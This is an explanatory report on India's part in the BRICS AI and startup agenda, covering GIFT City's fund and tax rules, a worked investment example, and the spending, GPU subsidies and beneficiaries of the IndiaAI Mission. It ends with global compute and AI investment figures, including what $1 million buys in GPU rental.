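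Russia and Iran have a more urgent interest in BRICS insurance. Sanctions stop Western firms, which are prominent in marine insurance and reinsurance, from covering many Russian and Iranian cargoes. At the summit Putin called for a BRICS insurance mechanism, according to AFP's *Putin Proposes Insurance Mechanism, Grain Market For BRICS* (2026). Iran proposed a joint reinsurance company with $10 billion in initial capital, RIA Novosti reported. That is as much cash as the five founders together have paid into the New Development Bank. A lab would cost far less because it would study risks, not pay claims, and it would let India cooperate on insurance without exposing Indian insurers to sanctions.

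Business Standard covered the lab in an article about AI and startups, and presented all of these measures as signs of India's central role in the group's technology agenda. The lab might use machine learning in its models, as many insurers do, and its flood maps or crop-loss records could help AI companies if it published them under a suitable licence. But as of early December 2026, India does not appear to have announced plans to do either, or an opening date. As described so far, the lab would not provide computing, models, data or money for AI work.

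GIFT City's regulator is also developing a market that could use better risk models. On 18 November, Evans (2026) reported in *IFSCA working group finalises ILS and SPI regulatory recommendations for India* that a working group had finished its recommendations on insurance-linked securities. The best-known kind is the catastrophe bond, in which investors put money into a special purpose insurer, a company that exists only to cover a particular set of risks. If a specified disaster happens, the money pays claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back with interest.

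The working group would require full collateral from special purpose insurers but no minimum paid-up capital, according to *IFSCA working group recommends special purpose insurer regime for GIFT City* (Hayes, 2026). An insurer that has promised up to $50 million would already hold $50 million in collateral, so a separate cushion would add little. Buyers of the bonds these insurers issue rely heavily on risk models, and a nearby lab could supply those models.

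### A financial centre outside India's currency rules

GIFT City is a business district between Ahmedabad and Gandhinagar. Modi promoted it when he was chief minister of Gujarat, and its international financial services centre began operating in 2015. The centre occupies only part of the district, so a software company elsewhere in the district works under normal Indian rules.

Indian currency law treats a bank or fund inside the centre as if it were in another country, though Indian courts and criminal law still apply. The bank or fund can hold, lend and invest dollars and other foreign currencies without many of the controls that apply in Mumbai, and it uses rupees mainly for local expenses such as rent. For an Indian resident, investing in a fund there counts as sending money abroad, and individuals can normally send no more than $250,000 a year.

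The centre has had its own regulator, the International Financial Services Centres Authority (IFSCA), since 2020. Elsewhere in India, a group with a bank, an insurer and an investment fund would deal with three regulators. IFSCA regulates all three types of business, so it can write one set of rules for a company that combines them, and an applicant deals with only one regulator.

Financial companies in the centre also get a tax holiday, which lets them deduct all of their business profits from taxable income for a period of years. An AI startup cannot qualify just by renting space there, because the holiday is for financial services and some approved related work. Founders benefit only if lower costs bring in more investors or lead fund managers to charge less.

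### From a dollar account to a startup

Paula, an imaginary investor in São Paulo, wants to invest in Indian AI companies through a venture capital fund at GIFT City, where the usual minimum is $250,000. The fund's manager has registered with IFSCA, rented an office in the centre, hired qualified staff and filed a document that sets out the fund's strategy, fees and risks. The fund can accept up to 50 investors. After identity checks, Paula sends $250,000 to the fund's account at a bank in GIFT City, where the money stays in dollars.

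The manager then finds a company in Mysuru that builds speech recognition for Kannada, and agrees to invest $1 million of the pooled money. Because currency law treats the fund as foreign, the deal must follow India's foreign investment rules. The fund must pay at least fair value for the shares. It also needs government approval if the company is in certain sectors, or if the fund exceeds the 10% limit on ownership from neighbouring countries.

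The fund sends the dollars to the startup's bank, which converts them at, say, 90 rupees to the dollar. The startup receives 90 million rupees, issues the shares and reports the deal to India's central bank within 30 days. It can now hire engineers, pay people to record Kannada speech and rent GPUs.

Five years later the fund sells its shares for 270 million rupees, three times what it paid. India taxes the 180 million rupee gain, usually at 12.5%, which comes to 22.5 million before any surcharge. If the dollar now costs 100 rupees, the remaining 247.5 million rupees are worth about $2.5 million. With no tax and an unchanged exchange rate, the fund would have received $3 million. Paula gets her share after the manager has taken fees and a portion of the profit.

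GIFT City therefore does not protect Paula from a weaker rupee or from Indian tax on her gains from Indian startup shares. The tax holiday covers the manager's profits, but the fund generally passes gains through to its investors, who owe the tax on them.

### Mumbai, Singapore and Mauritius

Paula could have invested in the same startup through a fund based elsewhere. Indian tax on a long-term gain from the startup's shares would usually be 12.5% wherever the fund was based, but other terms differ.

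| Fund's base | Usual currency | How India treats its investment in a startup | Tax on the manager's profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT City | Dollars | Foreign | None during the tax holiday |
| Mumbai | Rupees | Domestic, if Indians own and control the manager | About 25% |
| Singapore | Dollars | Foreign | Up to 17%, less with incentives |
| Mauritius | Dollars | Foreign | Up to 15%, less with exemptions |

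Under India's old tax treaties with Mauritius and Singapore, investors based in either country could sell Indian shares without paying Indian tax on the gain. India renegotiated both treaties in 2016 and now taxes gains on shares bought since April 2017. In January 2026, India's Supreme Court ruled against Tiger Global, an American investment firm that had sold its stake in the online retailer Flipkart through Mauritian companies in 2018. The firm had bought the shares before the treaty changed, so the ruling made even old Mauritian arrangements look less safe.

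The Mumbai fund has an advantage over GIFT City. If its manager is Indian-owned and Indian-controlled, its investments count as domestic even when much of the money comes from abroad, so the startup avoids the foreign investment rules on pricing and reporting. However, Paula would have to convert her dollars into rupees at the start and would probably need an Indian tax number. At GIFT City, she generally doesn't need a tax number or have to file an Indian tax return, provided the fund withholds the tax she owes.

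Managers in Mumbai also have to add 18% goods and services tax to their fees, while those at GIFT City generally do not. On a $100 million fund with a 2% annual fee, the tax is $360,000 a year, or $3.6 million over ten years, enough for seven initial investments of $500,000. Avoiding this tax matters more to Paula than the manager's tax holiday, because the manager has no duty to share that benefit with her.

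Singapore has more fund lawyers and experienced staff than GIFT City, and foreign investors know its courts well. It is also an obvious choice for a fund that wants to invest across Asia. A GIFT City fund can also invest outside India, and could use a foreign investor's dollars to back a company in Cairo or Addis Ababa without subjecting that money to India's limits on transfers abroad. That would make GIFT City a practical base for the proposed BRICS startup fund. Members have not chosen the fund's legal seat, and China might prefer a third country to a place with an Indian regulator and Indian courts.

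### The changes of 2025 and 2026

India has made the centre cheaper for small funds. In February 2025 IFSCA replaced its fund rules and cut the minimum size of most funds for professional and wealthy investors from $5 million to $3 million. A $3 million fund could make perhaps ten investments of $250,000 after costs. Managers of larger funds seldom want investments that small, because checking a tiny company can take as much work as checking a big one. IFSCA also decided in 2025 to let registered managers run funds for firms with no office at GIFT City, which saves a new venture firm the cost of opening one.

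The government has extended the tax relief as well. In its 2025 budget it gave companies until March 2030 to start operations and still qualify for several of the concessions. In the 2026 budget it doubled the tax holiday, so a company at GIFT City can now deduct its profits for twenty consecutive years out of its first twenty-five, up from ten out of fifteen, and then pays tax at 15%.

For a manager who earns $2 million a year in fees and spends $1.2 million on staff and rent, the tax holiday saves about $200,000 a year compared with a 25% tax rate. That is a good reason to move an office, but it seldom determines whether a venture fund succeeds.

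GIFT City lost one of its advantages when India abolished the "angel tax", a change that helped founders across the country. The tax applied when a startup sold shares for more than the tax office thought they were worth, and many young companies had trouble proving their value. Money from recognised funds, including those at GIFT City, was exempt, which gave founders one reason to prefer an investor from the centre.

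Since 2024, Indian public companies have also been able to list their shares directly on the exchanges at GIFT City and raise foreign currency there. Before that, Indian companies that wanted foreign shareholders usually listed in Mumbai, where foreigners could register to trade, or set up a parent company abroad. In early 2026, XED, an executive education company, launched the first share offering under the new rules, seeking about $12 million.

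Most AI startups are far from listing. A company that loses money and has no product would struggle to sell shares to the public anywhere. A successful exchange could still help startups at an early stage, because investors are more willing to buy shares when they can see how they will sell them. But a listing is useful only if enough people trade on the exchange, and the exchanges in Mumbai have far more buyers for Indian shares.

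### BeyondSeed's angel fund

A private company is already trying to use GIFT City for small investments. VCCircle's *BeyondSeed to launch GIFT City angel fund for global investors* (July 2026) reported that BeyondSeed, an early-stage investment platform, planned to launch BeyondSeed Global Angel Fund I there.

Angel investors put their own money into very young companies. In a typical angel fund, each investor decides deal by deal whether to take part, whereas the manager of Paula's venture fund chooses for everyone. An engineer in Dubai who knows medical imaging could back a company that reads X-rays and decline one that sells advertising software.

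As an invented example, ten such investors could each put $30,000 into a startup through the fund. The $300,000 might pay a few engineers in Bengaluru for a year and cover some computing. If the ten invested directly, the startup would have ten foreign shareholders instead of one, each with identity documents to check and a signature to collect at the next funding round. Avoiding that paperwork particularly helps a company with five employees and no lawyer.

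Whether this would bring in more money depends on who invests. Some of the ten may be Indians living abroad who have never backed a startup in India because the process looked too difficult, and their money would be new. Others may already invest in Indian companies through Singapore, and the fund would give them a cheaper way to invest the same $30,000.

### New capital or old business at a new address

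The same question applies to GIFT City as a whole, and it cannot be answered from the headline figures. According to IANS's *Gujarat CM pitches GIFT City as global gateway at World Bank roundtable* (2026), the centre's chief executive, Sanjay Kaul, told a World Bank meeting in August 2026 that it had more than 1,200 registered entities, that its banks held assets of over $111 billion in March, and that its exchanges had a monthly turnover of more than $130 billion.

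Funds account for much less. In the autumn of 2025 the centre had nearly 200 registered fund managers and about 300 funds, with roughly $26 billion in commitments. Investors pay their commitments in instalments, so the funds had invested less than the full amount. Many of the funds trade listed shares or invest outside India, so only part of the total could reach an Indian startup.

The exchange turnover is the clearest case of business that moved to GIFT City from elsewhere. Most of it comes from contracts on the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies. These contracts traded in Singapore until July 2023, when the Indian and Singaporean exchanges moved them to GIFT City. The turnover also counts the full value of the shares behind each contract, although traders put down only a fraction of it. India gained fees and jobs from the move, but the $130 billion in turnover does not measure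 investment in Indian companies.

Some of the banking has a similar history. Indian companies borrow dollars from banks at GIFT City, and many could previously borrow from the same banks' branches in Singapore or London. India has also encouraged funds to relocate. Since 2021 its tax law has let a foreign fund transfer its assets to GIFT City without an immediate tax bill. When a fund relocates, the centre's figures rise, but the startups the fund has already backed get no extra money.

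National venture investment shows no obvious surge either. Bain & Company reports that it fell from over $38 billion in 2021 to about $14 billion in 2024, while the number of funds at GIFT City grew quickly. This is weak evidence against GIFT City's effectiveness, because higher interest rates reduced venture investment in most countries. It does suggest that GIFT City is still too small to offset a change in investors' mood.

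Supporters can point to large investors that have chosen the centre. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state investor from a BRICS member, decided to set up a fund there, reportedly worth $4 to 5 billion. It had long invested in India, so some of this money might have come anyway. But a permanent base could lead it to invest more and to consider smaller deals that would not justify sending staff from Abu Dhabi.

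Remarks at the World Bank meeting supported both views. Riccardo Puliti, of the bank's private-sector arm, said that GIFT City was already emerging as a channel for international capital. Johannes Zutt, the bank's vice-president for South Asia, questioned whether the incentives were sustainable and whether the centre could attract global talent. He stressed the need for schools, healthcare and housing. Gujarat has already relaxed its alcohol ban in GIFT City to make it more attractive to outsiders.

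Kaul accepted that the centre could not rely on tax incentives for ever and would have to compete on regulation, legal certainty and talent. He said part of its next challenge was to mobilise much more international capital. Because his job is to promote GIFT City, his remarks are fairly good evidence that moving existing business there has been easier than finding new investors.

Relocation still has some value for startups. Fund managers in Gujarat will probably meet more Indian founders than those in Mauritius, and the managers' lawyers and accountants gain experience that later funds can use. These benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. The effect on capital would be easier to check, because IFSCA could ask every new fund how much of its money comes from first-time investors in India and publish the total each year.

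## India's public money and computing for AI companies

India built GIFT City to attract foreign money, but it also supports AI companies from its own budget, through programmes that pay for computing, research and shares in startups. These programmes are the domestic side of the "innovation-led growth" that India promoted at BRICS, meaning growth that comes more from new products and better methods than from extra workers and machines. India spends only about 0.65% of its GDP on research and development, while China spends more than 2.6%. Indian companies invest especially little in research, so the government offers to share the cost.

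### The IndiaAI Mission's budget

The IndiaAI Mission is India's main national AI programme. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of ₹104 billion over five years, or about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. More than 40% of this is for computing, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis by the Takshashila Institution, a policy institute in Bengaluru. Another ₹19.4 billion is for financing startups and ₹2 billion is for AIKosh, a platform for sharing datasets, according to veda.ng, a personal site that draws on government replies to parliament.

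The mission has spent its money slowly. The table shows its budgets and spending in billions of rupees, taken from *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology.

| Financial year (from April) | First budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 2025–26 | 20 | 8 | 2.6 by 31 December |
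| 2026–27 | 10 | – | – |

By the end of 2025, 21 months after the cabinet's approval, the mission had spent less than 3% of its total budget. The IT ministry told the committee that the early work had gone into setting up institutions and writing rules, and that activity had recently accelerated. That is a reasonable explanation for the first year but a weaker one for the second, when the ministry used only 32% of an already reduced budget in nine months. The ministry asked for ₹20 billion for 2026–27 and got half. The committee also criticised delays in buying GPUs, according to tele.net.in's *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays*.

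The mission has promised much more than it has paid. By May 2026 it had allocated ₹13.3 billion in computing subsidies, according to IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, a running total from the agency that carries out the mission. An allocation becomes spending only as the user consumes the computing and the provider bills for it. Takshashila Institution describes ₹11 billion of subsidy as already "disbursed" in February 2026, but that is four times what the mission had spent on everything by the end of December, so this figure must also refer to allocations.

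### GPUs that the government does not own

In March 2026 a minister told parliament that the IndiaAI Mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). Private cloud companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, own the GPUs and rent them to approved users at prices set by competitive bidding. The government pays part of the bill. This arrangement let the government offer a large number of GPUs within a year without building data centres.

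Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that the latest bidding round is for 10,000 more GPUs. In a change to how it pays, the government plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and allocate it as applicants apply, so the providers get paid even if nobody uses the chips.

This arrangement moves the risk of weak demand from the providers to taxpayers. An official gave ₹57 and ₹168 an hour as example prices. If the government bought every hour of all 10,000 GPUs at those rates, it would owe between ₹5 billion and ₹15 billion a year, compared with a 2026–27 budget of ₹10 billion for the whole mission.

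The government will also own some computing capacity outright. By August it had ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion calculations a second, for a state data centre in Delhi, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

### How a startup applies and what it pays

A startup first needs recognition from the department for industry and internal trade, which only companies and partnerships registered in India can get. IndiaAI also requires experience in AI and either ₹5 million (about $55,000) in annual revenue or ₹10 million (about $110,000) in funding. These minimums exclude hobby projects, but also promising teams with little revenue and no investor.

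A founder logs in to the IndiaAI mission's website with an Indian digital identity service and uploads her documents. Once officials have verified them, she submits a proposal describing her technical approach, its expected impact and the computing she needs. According to IndiaAI, the system automatically approves requests for under 5,000 GPU hours. Larger requests go to a committee, which accepts applications from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next. A founder who applies on 25 March gets a decision on 10 April, while one who applies a day later has to wait until 10 May. After approval, she has 30 days to start using the computing.

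Ministers usually quote a price of ₹65 per GPU hour, about 72 cents, but few companies training a model would pay that little. The average winning bid in early 2025 was ₹115, and the government covered up to 40% of the cost, according to a 2025 reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. The full subsidy would lower the price to ₹69, so ₹65 is probably an average across all types of chip after the subsidy. The next table uses the March 2026 prices in IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* and assumes the full 40% subsidy.

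| Nvidia GPU | Typical use | Price per GPU hour | After 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | Translation, small models | ₹45 | ₹27 |
| L40S | Image recognition, medium models | ₹68 | ₹41 |
| H100, in groups of eight | Training large models | ₹153 | ₹92 |
| B200 | The most demanding work | ₹323 | ₹194 |

Applicants who don't read the price list closely could pay more for less memory. Eight 40-gigabyte A100 chips cost ₹3,176 an hour, while eight 80-gigabyte ones cost ₹1,087. Each price comes from the bids for that exact configuration, and few providers may have wanted to offer the older 40-gigabyte chips.

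Suppose a startup in Mysuru wants eight H100s for 20 days to adapt an open-weight model to Kannada. That is 3,840 GPU hours, few enough for automatic approval. The full price is about ₹588,000, of which the startup pays about ₹353,000 ($3,900). The subsidy covers the other ₹235,000 (about $2,600), which would pay an engineer for a month or two.

The rental period may be a bigger problem than the price. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant quoted in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), says leases last no more than seven days, which creates "real operational risk" for such work. The Mysuru company would have to renew twice during its run. It can save its progress and resume, but would lose days if the chips had gone to someone else.

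### Who has received the computing

The mission had approved 190 projects by March 2026. Government bodies ran 78 of them, startups and other small firms ran 76, and academics and students ran 36. By August the total had reached 237, with 9.3 million GPU hours approved, ANI reported. That averages about 39,000 hours per project, equivalent to running four or five GPUs for a year, which is enough to adapt existing models or train small ones.

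The few organisations that build large models get far more. According to the Takshashila Institution, more than 85% of the computing subsidy has gone to Indian generative models. Sarvam AI, the best-known builder, received 4,096 H100s, with a subsidy of ₹987 million towards a bill of ₹2.47 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI*. Over the reported six months, those chips could supply about 18 million GPU hours. That is about twice the government's total of 9.3 million for all 237 projects, which evidently excludes such allocations.

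The biggest recipient is BharatGen, a university consortium rather than a startup. In September 2025 the government announced about ₹9.9 billion for the consortium, which IIT Bombay leads. If all of that is for computing, it accounts for three quarters of the ₹13.3 billion allocated by May 2026.

There is a fair argument for concentrating the subsidy. Hari Balaji of the consulting firm EY told Singh that India should give its subsidised GPUs to "a few deserving players", because scale matters so much for the most advanced models. Splitting Sarvam's 4,096 chips among 500 startups would have given each about eight, too few to train a large model from scratch. But most startups don't want to train one. Kate says more than 60% of those asking for access want GPUs to run finished models for their customers. They would gain more from small, dependable allocations, and would benefit from other companies'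 large allocations only if the resulting models were good and open to them.

The state may take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for its support, in connection with a $300 million funding round that values the company at $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $15–30 million, more than the $11 million subsidy.

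### Idle chips and long waits

In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Two weeks later, founders complained in the newspaper's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that they could not get them. Sheetal Lalwani, co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said he was waiting three to six months for GPUs.

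Both accounts can be true because they mostly concern different things. Juspay wants GPUs under its own control so that heavy use does not raise its bill. CynLr, a robotics company, waits months for a card to arrive. Renting a shared GPU in a Mumbai data centre by the week would not suit either company well. The mission's 40% discount is also unattractive to very young startups that can get computing free elsewhere. Commercial cloud providers often give them free credits for the first year, says Rahul Agarwalla of the investment firm SenseAI Ventures.

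The application process probably deters others. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted just over 300 users in February, with 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs in use, and suggested that bureaucracy might explain the low use. An Economic Times report cited by veda.ng put use lower, at 7,418 of 33,099 committed GPUs. The institution proposes vouchers that startups could spend at any cloud provider that meets common technical standards, on condition that they publish the models and datasets they make. The vouchers would remove much of the waiting. The publication rule is harder to justify for a small company whose only asset is its model, but India could limit it to the largest grants.

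Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that an earlier national AI computer had downtime and that running a system dependably is harder than building it. He also said that much of the available hardware is better for running models than for training the most advanced ones.

The supply of GPUs will probably grow whatever the mission does. Rajan Anandan of the venture firm Peak XV predicts that active GPUs could reach a million within two years, according to Business Standard's *India's AI, startup boom still in early stages, says Peak XV's Anandan* (2026). He invests in Indian startups, so he has reason to be optimistic. But even if the total reaches only half a million, the mission's GPUs will make up less than a tenth of it, and which users the government subsidises will matter more than how many GPUs it can list.

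### Indian models and data

The government has chosen 20 proposals for Indian AI models. Twelve are for large models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and speech, and eight are for small language models. By August 2026 Sarvam had launched language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters and a product called Indus. Gnani.AI had released a model that turns speech directly into speech, BharatGen had released a set of multilingual models, and Avataar AI had released a video generator, ANI reported.

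Speech matters in India because many people read with difficulty or type in a language that software handles badly. The Takshashila Institution sees the Indian models mainly as a way for people to use public services in their own languages, and says American and Chinese models still have the most advanced reasoning. Spending limited money on models for this purpose is sensible, because a farmer who asks in Odia about a crop subsidy does not need the most advanced reasoning.

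Sarvam's plans show how far Indian companies still rely on foreign models. In November it announced a service that would run open-weight models, several of them Chinese, for customers. Critics asked whether a company with state-subsidised GPUs should build a business on foreign models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, call the question legitimate but think the policies that led Sarvam to this choice matter more. They want India to judge its AI policy by the depth of the whole industry rather than by how many companies it selects or how much computing it hands out. The service could help Indian startups by giving them strong models from a domestic supplier.

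Data get much less money than chips. AIKosh's ₹2 billion is about 2% of the mission's total. The platform had 11,000 registered users by December 2025 and held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026, according to PIB, the government's press office. But Subbarao thinks Indian-language data remain too scarce. He told Singh, "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus."

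At the end of October the IT ministry launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The handbook may help a hospital's lawyers agree to a request for X-rays, but the hospital would still have to spend money preparing the images.

### The fund of funds and the research fund

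India also invests in startups through larger programmes that cover many technologies. The first Fund of Funds for Startups dates from 2016, and the cabinet approved a second of the same size in February 2026. The Research, Development and Innovation (RDI) fund, which the cabinet approved in July 2025, is ten times as large as either.

| Programme | Size | Route from the budget to a company | Known results | Share for AI |
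|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund of Funds for Startups (2016) | ₹100 billion ($1.1 billion) | A state-backed development bank, then venture funds, which buy shares | All committed to about 145 venture funds | No published figure |
| Second fund of funds (2026) | ₹100 billion | Much the same | No published payments | Not fixed |
| RDI fund | ₹1 trillion ($11 billion) over six years | A national research foundation, then fund managers, which lend or buy shares | No published total for companies | One of several priority fields |
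| IndiaAI startup financing | ₹19.4 billion ($216 million) | Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Ten startups sent to a programme in France | All of it |

The older fund of funds has the best record. A venture fund that takes its money must invest at least twice that amount in recognised Indian startups, and by early 2026 these venture funds had invested about ₹255 billion in some 1,370 companies. The average of about $2 million per company is useful to a young AI startup. However, the total includes private money, some of which would have reached the same startups anyway, and the government has paid out less than the ₹100 billion it committed.

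Indian officials thus have ten years' experience with the design that a BRICS fund of funds would need. They also know that it takes a long time, because venture funds have to raise their private share before they can invest. An AI startup that needs GPUs this quarter cannot wait that long.

The RDI fund works mainly through loans. The research foundation makes cheap, long-term loans to second-level managers, who lend the money to companies at little or no interest. The managers can instead buy shares in startups. Takshashila Institution explains that the fund takes only technology that has reached level 4 on a nine-level readiness scale, roughly a working version in a laboratory. A company planning a medical model, for example, would have to build and test it before applying.

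The RDI fund's spending is as hard to judge as the IndiaAI Mission's. The government budgeted ₹200 billion for 2025–26, cut it to ₹30 billion during the year, and budgeted ₹200 billion again for 2026–27. If AI received even a tenth of a full year's budget, that would be twice what the mission gets, so the fund could become the more important source of money for AI. But AI competes for this money with energy, quantum computing, space and biotechnology, and the government has not reserved a share for any of these fields.

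Of these programmes, only the IndiaAI Mission's financing line is certain to reach AI companies. The French programme can't have used much of that line's ₹19.4 billion, and the government does not appear to have published what it has done with the rest.

### Bharat Innovates and the industry's claims

At the summit, Modi took Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping, Iran's president Masoud Pezeshkian and others around BRICS Bharat Innovates, an exhibition of Indian startups at Bharat Mandapam, according to IANS's *‘Innovation from India solutions for world’* (2026). India's education ministry organised it with the foreign ministry. The 37 startups worked in "deep tech", meaning products based on new science or engineering, and came from a group of 120 that India had taken to Nice in June.

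All 37 companies were Indian. The organisers want to connect such firms with foreign investors, universities and incubators, so the exhibition was a form of export promotion, and it was a good one if any visiting minister became a customer. IANS reported no orders or investments from it. Giving each of the other members a stand for two or three startups would have cost little and suited the summit's theme of cooperation better.

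Gopal Jain of Gaja Capital told Business Standard that India's large domestic market lets companies test their products "at population scale". The UPI payment system helps make this possible. It handles more than 20 billion transactions a month, so an Indian startup can charge millions of people a few rupees each. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India.

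That second figure also shows the weakness in the argument, because American companies can test their products on Indians too, and they have more money. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in India at about $1.2 billion in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $109 billion in the United States. Sarvam's $300 million round equals a quarter of India's total for that year. The government prefers to cite another Stanford ranking, which places India third in the world for AI competitiveness. That ranking covers skills and research as well as money, and India is the second-largest contributor to AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

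Foreign companies have also announced tens of billions of dollars of investment in Indian data centres. That will increase the supply of computing, but the owners will rent it to any paying customer, and much of it may serve customers outside India.

Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, told Business Standard that India could be a "trusted technology bridge and design engine for the Global South". His case is strongest in chip design. The government has backed 24 design projects, and by March Indian designers had completed 16 chip designs and factories had produced seven of them, according to IANS.

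India cannot yet supply the chips that AI companies need most. The factory that Tata Electronics is building in Gujarat will use 28- to 110-nanometre processes, which suit chips for cars and electricity meters. Leading GPUs use processes of around 5 nanometres or finer, and nearly all come from Taiwan. But India can buy advanced American chips more easily than China can, and could rent computing on them to customers in Africa or Latin America, as far as American export rules allow.

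### Indian digital systems abroad

Jain cites India's digital public infrastructure as a precedent for AI platforms that would serve the wider Global South. This infrastructure includes UPI and Aadhaar, an identity number that almost every adult in India has.

The best evidence for his view comes from Ethiopia, another BRICS member. It built its national digital identity system, Fayda, on MOSIP, an open-source identity platform from the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore. Tens of millions of Ethiopians have registered. The Philippines and Morocco also use MOSIP. Its developers drew on India's experience with Aadhaar but wrote new software that any government can run and change without depending on an Indian company.

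India's payment system, UPI, has spread less widely. Indian tourists can use it in some shops in the UAE, Singapore and France, but this does little for local startups. Namibia and Peru have signed agreements for Indian help in building their own versions. Brazil didn't need help because its central bank launched Pix, a very successful instant payment system, in 2020.

Ethiopia's digital identity system, Fayda, is a real precedent, but it needed a lot of local spending even though the software was free. The World Bank approved $350 million for the project in 2023, to pay for things such as registration equipment and staff. AI would need more continuing support than an identity system does. Fayda stores much the same information about people as India's Aadhaar does, but a speech model trained on Hindi and Tamil would not work for Amharic. Ethiopian engineers could reuse the Indian training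 methods and code, but they would have to record Amharic speech and rent GPUs.

### What companies from other BRICS countries can use

India's subsidised computing is for "Indian start-ups and academia", according to NeGD's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, a government publication. Hana, the imaginary founder in Addis Ababa, cannot apply with her Ethiopian company. She could register a new company in India, but that company would be an Indian startup, and she would still need Indian recognition, a digital login and the minimum revenue or funding. The fund of funds also requires investment in startups that India recognises, and the RDI fund is meant to strengthen Indian technology.

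Indian taxpayers pay for these programmes, and India, like most governments, limits such support to domestic companies. India's biggest contributions to AI access therefore don't extend beyond India, while it offered BRICS mostly meetings, platforms and a fund with no money.

Models are one of two things that can cross the border. Sarvam has published the weights of its 30- and 105-billion-parameter models, so Hana can download them today, although a Chinese or American model may handle Amharic better. Other Indian developers can keep their models private, because companies keep the intellectual property and the mission does not require them to share what they make.

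The other is spare computing. Business Standard reported that officials are likely to encourage the mission's providers to sell GPU time to customers anywhere in the world. Foreigners would pay commercial rates, because the mission's low prices depend on the subsidy. Hana would gain another supplier, but it might not be cheaper.

India could do more at little cost, since so many of the GPUs are idle. One percent of the time on 38,231 GPUs is 3.3 million hours a year, more than a third of what all 237 Indian projects had received by August. Giving those hours free to startups and universities in other BRICS countries would cost the Indian government about $4.3 million a year, at the average bid of about ₹115 an hour. The government does not appear to have made such an offer.

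## What startup money can buy in AI

Free GPU hours help a founder only if she lacks computing power. She may instead need data, an engineer or a reliable internet connection, and money buys some of these much faster than others. Needs also differ between BRICS members, mainly because China has far more computing power and investment than the rest.

### Where the computing and investment are

The United States has received 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and China about 10%. The research group Epoch AI estimated these shares in *Geopolitics of AI*, using customs records and data on China's own chip production. The other BRICS members share the remaining 18% or so with Europe, Japan and the rest of the world.

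Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 is an Nvidia GPU from 2022 that researchers often use as a unit of computing power.)

Ownership of AI chips is even more unequal. Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A data centre in Brazil may therefore belong to an American company. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026), which compares national AI policies with countries' actual positions in the supply chain, warns that neither a local site nor a local headquarters by itself gives a government control. For a founder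 in Johannesburg, it matters more whether the owner will rent chips to her and at what price.

The world has about 17.1 million H100-equivalents of AI computing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Even if all 38,231 GPUs in India's public programme matched H100s, they would make up about 0.2% of that. Africa, which includes three BRICS members, has less than 1%, according to research that *LLM Harms* (2025) reviews. The UAE is better placed than most members. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) counts it in the "Compute North", the countries with advanced chips that others have to rent.

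The gap in private investment is similar. Stanford HAI counted $285.9 billion invested in American AI companies in 2025, $12.4 billion in Chinese ones and $4.1 billion in Indian ones. Saudi Arabia, whose BRICS membership is unclear, received $2 billion. No other BRICS member was among the top fifteen countries, so each probably received less than Sweden, which ranked fifteenth with $970 million.

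These figures cover only companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, which excludes many startups a BRICS fund might help. They also leave out Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses a different database and counts only venture capital, but gives a similar figure for China, $13.9 billion.

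Estimates for India differ much more. Angel One's *India’s Share of Global AI Funding Stands at 0.6% in 2025* (2026) reports that the data firm CB Insights found only $1.34 billion of AI funding there in 2025, about a third of Stanford's figure. Databases define AI companies differently, and a few large deals can change a small country's total. China is clearly ahead of India on either estimate, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

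### How far $1 million goes

In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 GPU cost $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At $2.74, $1 million buys about 365,000 GPU hours, enough to run about 42 H100s non-stop for a year. At the median advertised price, it buys about 283,000 hours. At India's subsidised price of about $1 an hour, it would buy almost a million, but only for Indian users.

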